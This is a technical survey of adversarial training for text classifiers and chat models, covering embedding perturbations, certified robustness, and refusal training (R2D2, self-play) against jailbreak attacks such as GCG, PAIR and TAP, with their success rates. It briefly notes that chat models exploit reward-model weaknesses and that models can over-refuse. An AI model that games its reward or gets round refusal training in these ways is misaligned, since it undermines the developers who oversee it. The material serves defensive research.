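A single gradient computation can replace the word search if the attacker may move the embeddings freely. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced this for text. Write $s$ for the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector, and $L$ for the loss. The perturbation is

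$$r_{\text{adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_s L}{\|\nabla_s L\|_2}.$$

The fraction is the gradient scaled to length 1, so $r_{\text{adv}}$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest and has length $\epsilon$, the radius of the perturbation set. Suppose a text's embedding had only two numbers and the gradient were (3, 4). The gradient's length is 5, so with a radius of 1 the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8). To first order, the loss rises by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The actual increase differs if the gradient changes along the perturbation.

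The outer step then lowers the sum of two losses, one on the original embeddings and one on the perturbed embeddings with the same label:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(y_n\mid s_n;\theta)+\log p(y_n\mid s_n+r_{\text{adv},n};\theta)\Big].$$

The model could undermine adversarial training by making all its embeddings very large, so that a perturbation of fixed length hardly matters. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a standard mean and variance.

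Adding random noise to the embeddings is much weaker than adding an adversarial perturbation. In the example, the vector (0.8, −0.6) also has length 1, but it changes the loss by 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 because it is at right angles to the gradient. When each word's embedding has hundreds of numbers, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so it changes the loss very little. On IMDB reviews, every adversarial method Miyato and colleagues tried gave a lower error rate than every form of noise.

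"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" perturbs word embeddings during training. It proposes this only as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. The best variant replaces the label with the model's own output and penalises the KL divergence between its outputs with and without the perturbation, so it can also learn from unlabelled reviews. It cut the error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%.

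Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, also wanted better accuracy, not security. They replaced the single step with several. Let $X$ be the matrix of embeddings, $\delta_t$ the perturbation after $t$ steps, and $g(\delta_t)$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. Each step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right).$$

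Each step moves the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient, and the projection $\Pi$ then shrinks it to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. For example, two steps of length 1 in the direction (3, 4) take a perturbation from zero to (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. If $\epsilon = 1.5$, the projection shrinks it to (0.9, 1.2).

This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues used for images. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so $K$ steps multiply the cost of training roughly by $K$. But the backward pass that gives the gradient for the embeddings also gives the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Standard PGD discards the weight gradients from the intermediate steps, whereas FreeLB averages them over all $K$ steps and then updates the weights once. Its objective is approximately

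$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ \max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the region that the perturbation can reach in $t$ steps without leaving the radius $\epsilon$. The model thus learns from perturbations at every stage of the search, as if each batch were $K$ times larger. Some models randomly switch off units during training, and for these FreeLB keeps the same units off for all $K$ steps, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network.

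On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, adversarial training with FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a larger model of the same kind, from 88.5 to 88.8. By contrast, adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean inputs, by as much as 10 points on CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that must produce text, because it can move embeddings to points that correspond to no text. This holds only if the perturbation radius is large enough to include the embeddings of the words an attacker would substitute. With a very small radius, the perturbed vector cannot reach the embedding of a synonym.

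### Eleven defences under the same attacks

By 2021, developers had many defences to choose from but little basis for comparing them. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons. Papers used different sources of synonyms and different limits on queries and altered words in their attacks, and most tested only a few attacks. Many defences also used the attacker's own list of synonyms during training, which a real defender would not have.

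They imposed four limits on every attack:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original on an automatic measure.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate replacements.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article and 10% in an IMDB review. The reviews are longer, at 208 words on average against 44.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

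The limit of 50 replacements came from experiments in which further candidates hardly lowered BERT's accuracy. Defenders had to build their synonym lists from different word vectors than the attackers used.

All the defences in the comparison protect BERT. ADA is adversarial data augmentation, and MixADA also trains on blends of examples. PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT perturb embeddings within a fixed radius. DNE and ASCC keep the perturbation inside the region spanned by a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. SAFER and RanMASK run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input, with synonyms swapped in or words masked out, and combine the results. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB. The table gives percentage accuracy on the whole clean test set and on 1,000 sampled texts attacked with TextFooler (TF), TextBugger (TB) and BERT-Attack (BA).

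| Defence | AG News, clean | TF | TB | BA | IMDB, clean | TF | TB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| ADA | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
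| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

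Under TextFooler on AG News, FreeLB++ beats the next best method, plain data augmentation, by 12.9 points, and RanMASK, which Li and colleagues treat as the previous best, by 13.6. FreeLB++ also has the highest clean accuracy on both data sets, though InfoBERT and PGD-K each equal it on one. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, six other defences do better, including the original FreeLB. On IMDB, its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack is only 1.4 points, which is within sampling error for 1,000 reviews.

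Data augmentation doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, but it made almost no difference under BERT-Attack on IMDB. IMDB reviews are longer, so the edited examples cover a smaller share of the possible edits. Data augmentation also requires the developer to know the attack in advance.

When Li and colleagues let the defences use the attacker's synonym list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Earlier papers that allowed this therefore overstated how well these methods would do against an attacker with a different list.

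How SAFER combines its copies mattered even more. In the table, it averages their logits, but if the copies vote instead, its accuracy under TextFooler rises to 78.6%. The share of votes for the leading label is often close to 100%, so replacing a word doesn't change the confidence that TextFooler measures, and the attack stops. This resembles the false resistance that Raina and colleagues produced by enlarging the logits. Li and colleagues recommend averaging in future comparisons.

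### Why a larger radius helped

FreeLB++ removes the limit on the length of the perturbation and takes more steps. Researchers had usually set this limit, called the radius, to a very small value, such as 0.01. In a separate test on AG News, Li and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 36.1% and then 45.8% for FreeLB, and from 21.8% to 43.6% and then 45.2% for PGD. Removing the limit gave the same results as a radius of 1.

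Each step has length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps from zero the perturbation can be at most $t\alpha$ long. If the radius is larger than this, the number of steps limits how far the search can go. On AG News, FreeLB++ did best under attack with 30 steps, which require 30 forward and backward passes per batch instead of the one in ordinary training. Li and colleagues suggest that a short search explores too little of the embedding space to prepare the model for a strong attack. This fits the point that a search within a small radius can't reach synonyms, but it doesn't explain why a larger radius failed to improve FreeLB under BERT-Attack.

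Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack fell beyond 30 steps. Li and colleagues think that the perturbed embeddings eventually stop resembling the original text, so the model learns from examples whose labels are no longer correct.

Embedding perturbations did much worse in a later benchmark. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT alongside methods that make a model less confident. On short film-review excerpts, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.59% to 8.73%, and DeBERTa's from 8.57% to 8.73%. They argue that the perturbation methods overfit to particular attack patterns. The best results came from training at a high temperature, as Raina and colleagues had proposed.

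The two benchmarks are compatible, however. Wang and Lin used five steps of length 0.03 from a starting perturbation of at most 0.05, so the perturbation could not exceed 0.2, and they did not test FreeLB++. They also kept TextAttack's default settings instead of Li and colleagues' limits, so the absolute figures are not comparable. They attacked every text in the test sets, which avoids the sampling error of smaller tests. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which compares a newer defence with eleven others on BERT, uses 500 IMDB reviews for its TextFooler test, so the standard error can exceed two percentage points.

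### Guarantees for a fixed list of synonyms

All these scores depend on which attacks the researchers tried. For some classifiers, Jia and colleagues instead proved that no combination of permitted synonyms changes the answer. They used interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values through the network rather than a single value.

For each word position $i$ and each embedding coordinate $j$, the method takes the smallest and largest values among the permitted words $S(x,i)$:

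$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,$$

where $\phi(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$. Suppose "film" has the embedding (1, 2), "movie" (3, 1) and "picture" (2, 4). The first coordinate then lies between 1 and 3, and the second between 1 and 4. If a unit in the next layer computes twice the first coordinate minus the second, its value must lie between 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The real values are 0, 5 and 0. The interval is wider than it needs to be because it includes points such as (1, 4) that belong to none of the three words.

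The calculation continues layer by layer until it gives an upper bound on the loss. If the classifier still gives the correct label in the worst case the bounds allow, no permitted combination of synonyms can make it misclassify the text. The check takes one pass through the network, however many combinations there are. It can fail for a text on which the classifier is robust, because the intervals are too wide.

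Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound, which also tightens the intervals. Jia and colleagues started with narrow intervals around the original words and widened them gradually. Using the full width from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. They also let the network learn a transformation of the word vectors that makes synonyms fit more tightly into a box. Without it, they could certify at most 52.2% of IMDB reviews.

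The table shows the results for a convolutional network on IMDB and a bag-of-words model on SNLI. The bag-of-words model adds up the word vectors of each sentence, and the SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Certified accuracy is the share of texts with a proof, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between it and the accuracy under the genetic attack.

| Data set and training | Under genetic attack | Certified |
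|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, random edits added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, random edits added | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, certified training | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The advantage over random edits is far smaller on SNLI, where the attacker may change only one sentence, so a few random variants cover much more of the perturbation set.

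Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI, and each pass over the data took two to four times as long. The IMDB network reached only 86% even on its training reviews, and making it larger did not help. The remaining errors were mostly on reviews that the network had originally been unsure about. It had classified only 14% of these reviews with more than 70% confidence, compared with 92% of those behind the ordinary network's errors.

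Giving all synonyms the same embedding might provide the same guarantee with less computation, but it can also give words with opposite meanings the same embedding. Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, those words to their neighbours, and so on. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The proof covers only substitutions from the chosen list, not synonyms outside the list, inserted or deleted words, or paraphrases. Goyal and colleagues describe interval methods as unsuitable for models that take characters or pieces of words as input, but *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* applies one to a character-based classifier.

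Network depth is a more serious obstacle. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to be useful on BERT. The paper certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews using its own method.

### Model size and computing power

The classifiers in these benchmarks are small by current standards. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are harder to fool, even without adversarial training. It used classifiers made from two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The six tasks were to detect spam, judge film reviews, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words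 is longer.

The main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends ten tokens to the text and repeatedly uses the gradient to find a better replacement for one of them. The other two attacks were BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token without access to the gradient, and a baseline that tries random tokens. The results include only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

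Increasing model size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models classified film reviews, the GCG success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Attacking a larger model took more computation in every case, because each query to it takes more.

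Adversarial training was far more reliable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. When drawing from the pool, they favoured recent attacks and high-loss ones. They also strengthened the attack from round to round, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped succeeding. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved.

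Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance, but more computation in total. That computation was still small compared with pretraining. On spam, Howe and colleagues gave the Pythia models adversarial training that used 0.001% of their pretraining compute, and an attack's success rate fell from half to less than 10%.

Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on a single text, and how that amount grows with the computation used for adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size, which means that doubling the computation for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. However, the attacker has to repeat the attack for each text, whereas the defender trains the model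 only once.

By this measure, the attacker gains more than the defender from extra computation at any fixed model size. But larger models start from a better position, and if the trend continues, attacking them could eventually take more computation than defending them. That is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and from one computationally intensive way of generating training attacks. Howe and colleagues note that perturbing the model's internal activations, as others have done with chat models, could shift the advantage towards the defender.

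### Attacks that differ from those in training

Howe and colleagues also tested their models on attacks not used in training. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG and mainly helped the smallest models, on which GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%.

Some models trained only on attacks at the end of the text failed when the attacker moved the attack elsewhere. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their resistance on spam, but smaller ones gained less from the training. No Pythia model was reliably resistant when the tokens were at the start. The models had presumably learned in part to discount the end of the text.

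Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied the same problem in models that give a text a score instead of a label. Some rank search results by relevance, and others, called reward models, rate the answers of a chat model during its training. An attacker wants an irrelevant passage or a poor answer to score too high. The defence adds a penalty whenever an altered text $x'$ outscores its original $x$:

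$$w\,\max\big(0,\ s(x')-s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the score and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Tamber and colleagues used this penalty with typing errors, gradient-guided token swaps and inserted sentences, and compared the results with PGD on the embeddings. Training on token swaps or PGD did not reliably protect a model against inserted sentences. Combining the methods could protect a model better than any single method, even against the attack used in that method's training, and also improved the models' performance on their ordinary task. The combination also helped reward models, whose weaknesses a chat model will exploit during training if doing so raises its score. In testing, they allowed attacks up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, and found that smaller budgets could make a model look more robust than it was.

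### Changed labels and lost accuracy

Adversarial training assumes that the altered text keeps its original label. When it doesn't, the model learns a wrong answer. Word vectors trained on ordinary text make such label changes likely, because "good" and "bad" occur in the same kinds of sentence. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten words closest to "good" in their ordinary classifier. Jia and colleagues avoided this with vectors that keep antonyms apart. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the attackers used such vectors but the defenders had to use ordinary ones. The poor results of DNE and ASCC may therefore come partly from false synonyms, as well as from the mismatch between the two lists.

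A developer can keep training labels correct by choosing attacks that cannot change the correct label. In Howe and colleagues' password task, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything after the user's password, so adding a suffix never changes the correct label. Likewise, adding an unrelated sentence to a search result should never make it more relevant. But training only on such attacks leaves out synonyms and paraphrases, for which the label is hardest to guarantee.

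The loss in clean accuracy varies widely, even for one method. SAFER, which swaps words at random, lost 0.2 points on AG News in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as the defence was strengthened. At higher strength, SAFER also swaps in words with unrelated meanings.

How well a defence works for moderation models can depend heavily on the data. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tests versions of BERT and RoBERTa that detect toxic text on two data sets, Jigsaw (online comments) and ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minority groups). One defence was data augmentation with three clean texts for every attacked one. On ToxiGen, it raised accuracy on attacked texts by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa, the best result of any method.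 On Jigsaw, it lowered accuracy on clean texts by 6.1 and 10.9 points. Switching off the two attention heads (small components of the network) that contributed most to the errors gave equal or better resistance on Jigsaw and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

The same study tried perturbing the embeddings with a single gradient step of radius 1, as in Miyato and colleagues' method. Training was stable on ToxiGen but collapsed on Jigsaw within a few passes over the data. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* attributes the collapse to two attention heads that dominated the gradient, so the perturbations kept affecting the same weakness and the model came to rely on those heads even more. On ToxiGen, the weaknesses were spread across more of the network.

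## Training chat models on searched attack prompts

A chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, so the inner step of adversarial training has to search for whole prompts, not just small edits. The outer step then trains the model to refuse or give another safe answer, or, for a prompt injection, to answer the user's own request as usual. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as restricting what the model will write, whereas adversarial training of a classifier makes its output less sensitive to changes in the input.

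### Refusal training on a fixed list

In ordinary refusal training, developers collect harmful requests $x$, pair each with a safe answer $y$, and adjust the weights to lower the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over these pairs. The requests may include jailbreaks written by human testers, but they stay the same while the model changes, because the training has no inner step that searches for new attacks.

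Training on attacks by human testers works well against plain requests but much less well against searched prompts. HarmBench contains 400 harmful text requests, and for most of them an automatic judge that agreed with human labels 93% of the time decides whether the model attempted the task. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained over several rounds of human attacks, complied with 0.8% of the requests as written. Under GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search that Howe and colleagues also used, it complied with 32.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter version complied with 37.5%. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and resistance across six model families, so a developer can't count on a larger model to be more resistant.

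### R2D2: a pool of attacks that improves during training

GCG needs about 20 minutes to build one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, using a single A100 GPU. Building new attacks for every weight update would therefore take far too long. Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps its attacks from one update to the next and improves them a little each time:

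1. Fill a pool with 180 test cases. Each consists of an attack prompt and a target string, the opening of a harmful answer.
2. Draw eight cases at random and run five GCG steps on each against the current weights.
3. Compute two losses on the improved prompts and a third on ordinary chat data.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the three losses, then return to step 2.
5. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

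The published run made 500 updates in 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. It drew 4,000 cases, counting repeats, and building a new one from scratch each time would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours in total. A case that was never reset was drawn about 22 times on average and so received about 110 GCG steps.

For an attack prompt $x$, a harmful target $t$ and a fixed refusal $r$, the two losses on the attack prompts are

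$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(r\mid x).$$

Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 90% and the refusal 5%. The away loss is then 2.30 and the toward loss is 3.00. If training brings the target down to 1% and the refusal up to 90%, the losses fall to 0.01 and 0.11. The away loss alone would not be enough, because a model could lower it by writing nonsense or by starting the same harmful answer with different words. The toward loss trains the model to write the refusal instead. The third loss, computed on a collection of conversations called UltraChat, keeps the model answering ordinary prompts.

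Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which has had no chat training. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, whose developers tuned the same base model for helpfulness but did not train it to avoid harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates over all 400 requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (request as written) | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
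| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN (evolves handwritten jailbreaks) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Few-shot (a language model imitates earlier attacks) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR (a language model revises its prompt after each reply) | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP (PAIR with a branching search) | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Of the compared models that relied on their own training, R2D2 resisted GCG best. But PAIR and TAP, which write fluent prompts, succeeded almost as often as before. TAP alone broke 60.8% of the cases, so the worst-case attack success rate was at least that high, compared with at least 75% for Zephyr. On the attacks in the table, Llama 2 7B Chat, which was not trained on GCG, did worse than R2D2 only against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different attacks.

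The refusals also did not extend to some requests that involved no attack. A quarter of HarmBench's requests include background material, such as a voter's profile to use in a misleading email. The R2D2 model complied with 48% of these as written, but with only 1% of the standard requests, which lack such material.

Zephyr is a weak baseline because almost any refusal training would have improved on it. A comparison with a model trained to refuse the same requests without the GCG suffixes would show how much the search contributed.

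The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, against 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The two models had different chat training, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much usefulness was lost to adversarial training. MT-Bench also does not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### Short training suffixes against long attacks

A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to choose and usually makes the attack stronger, but it also makes the search in training slower. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the training suffixes need to be. Their training objective is simpler than R2D2's, with no away loss:

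$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus s)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big].$$

Here $x\oplus s$ is a harmful request followed by a GCG suffix of fixed length, $y$ is a safe answer, and $(x_u,y_u)$ is an ordinary request with its answer. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between safety and usefulness.

The theoretical part studies a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem, each with $d$ input numbers, and it has to predict the answer for a new input. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and shifts each one by a limited distance. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and the later attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the prediction error is at most

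$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The last fraction is the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. With a training length of 10 and an attack length of 30, it equals 900/10,000 = 0.09. An attack length of 120 raises it to 1.44. Doubling the training length to 20 brings it back to 0.09, so when the attack becomes four times as long, the training suffix only has to double. The result describes how the two lengths should grow together but leaves open how much protection any particular pair gives, so it does not show that training on 10 tokens is enough against an attack of 100.

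The proof assumes normally distributed data, at most a constant multiple of $N$ appended examples, and a permitted shift that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. It also assumes infinitely long training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. None of these assumptions fits a chat model closely, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG attacks, the correlation between attack success and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the attack and training suffix lengths, was above 0.7 on every model. For other suffix attacks the correlation was often weaker or absent, in some cases because training had already cut their success to nearly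 zero. Other formulas that rise with the attack length and fall with the training length would also correlate with attack success, so a high correlation does not establish the square root specifically.

Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment, a practical finding that does not depend on the exact formula. Training Vicuna 7B, one of the five models, took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

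Training on longer suffixes did not give more protection against fluent attacks. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token ones. With only 100 test requests, the difference between 42% and 55% may be partly chance. The training also made all the models less useful. Their answers still beat Davinci003's in about half or more of the comparisons, but Davinci003 is an old OpenAI model and a weak baseline.

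### Attackers trained alongside the defender

PAIR's prompts come from a language model, so a natural remedy is to include such a model in the training loop. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model rewrites plain requests. It aims to make harmful requests harder to recognise as harmful, and to make harmless ones look suspicious while keeping them harmless. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompts. The model reasons privately before each turn and passes only the final text to the other role.

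A separate model, WildGuard, then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The two reward functions are

$$R_D=H+F+C_D,\qquad R_A=-H-F+C_A+V.$$

$H$ is positive if the defender's answer is harmless and negative otherwise. $F$ is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative if it does the reverse. The $C$ terms reward output in the required format. $V$ rewards the attacker for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless. If $H$ and $F$ each have size 1, their sum is:

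| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The harmless prompts are there to stop the defender from refusing everything. If all the prompts were harmful, a defender that always refused would score the full 2 points every time. With half of them harmless, as in Liu and colleagues' training data, it would average 1 point.

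They also prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game, in which a refusal always scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by using it, and the defender could then do better by refusing. Real training may never reach such an equilibrium. Also, "safe" here means only that the judge rates the answer safe.

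Liu and colleagues compared self-play with refusal training that used reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B, an open model that already had safety training. Both training runs also included the original model's answers to ordinary prompts.

| | Before | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
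| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Compliance, harmless prompts that resemble attacks | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Compliance, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play does better than the fixed list on two of the three attack sets but slightly reduces compliance. The largest gain is on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests for training. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 95%" is less impressive than it sounds, because it matches a fall from only 6.3% to 0.3% on Llama 3.1 8B, for plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks.

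PAIR is a harder test because it adapts to the model and because Liu and colleagues scored it with a different judge. Its success rate on Qwen2.5 14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The training game lasts only one turn, which may explain the smaller gain.

Such training can also go wrong if the attacker becomes repetitive, because the defender would learn to resist little else. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, and it kept producing "disinformation campaign" prompts whatever request it started from. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%.

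Excessive refusal remained a risk despite the harmless prompts. When Llama 3.1 8B trained through self-play without private reasoning, it complied with only 52.8% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 93.6% when it reasoned first. The reward also didn't measure the quality of answers. Without training on ordinary prompts, self-play lowered Qwen2.5 14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding that training restored the win rate but raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

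Other researchers have changed the rewards. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacker and a defender whose rewards need not add up to zero. They base the rewards on comparisons between pairs of outputs, which they expect to be harder to exploit than scores for single outputs. They report a defender that is more helpful and more resistant to attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) combines more detailed rewards with a staged curriculum.

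### When real-text attacks are worth their cost

Nearly all the computation in R2D2 goes into the search. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) counts the passes through the network using the batches in R2D2's public code, which contain 224 ordinary examples and 32 attacks, more than the eight that Mazeika and colleagues describe. If each GCG step tests 512 candidates, one weight update takes 82,368 forward passes, all but 288 of them for the search. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) say such attacks are often impractical for training. They build on methods that need less computation because they perturb embeddings, and on MixAT, which combines these perturbations with some text attacks.

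Adversarial training is done only once per model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, note that defences built into the weights add very little computation to each answer, whereas many others need extra model calls for every query. The training is therefore easier to justify for a model that will serve many users for a long time than for one its developer will soon replace, because each new model needs its own training.

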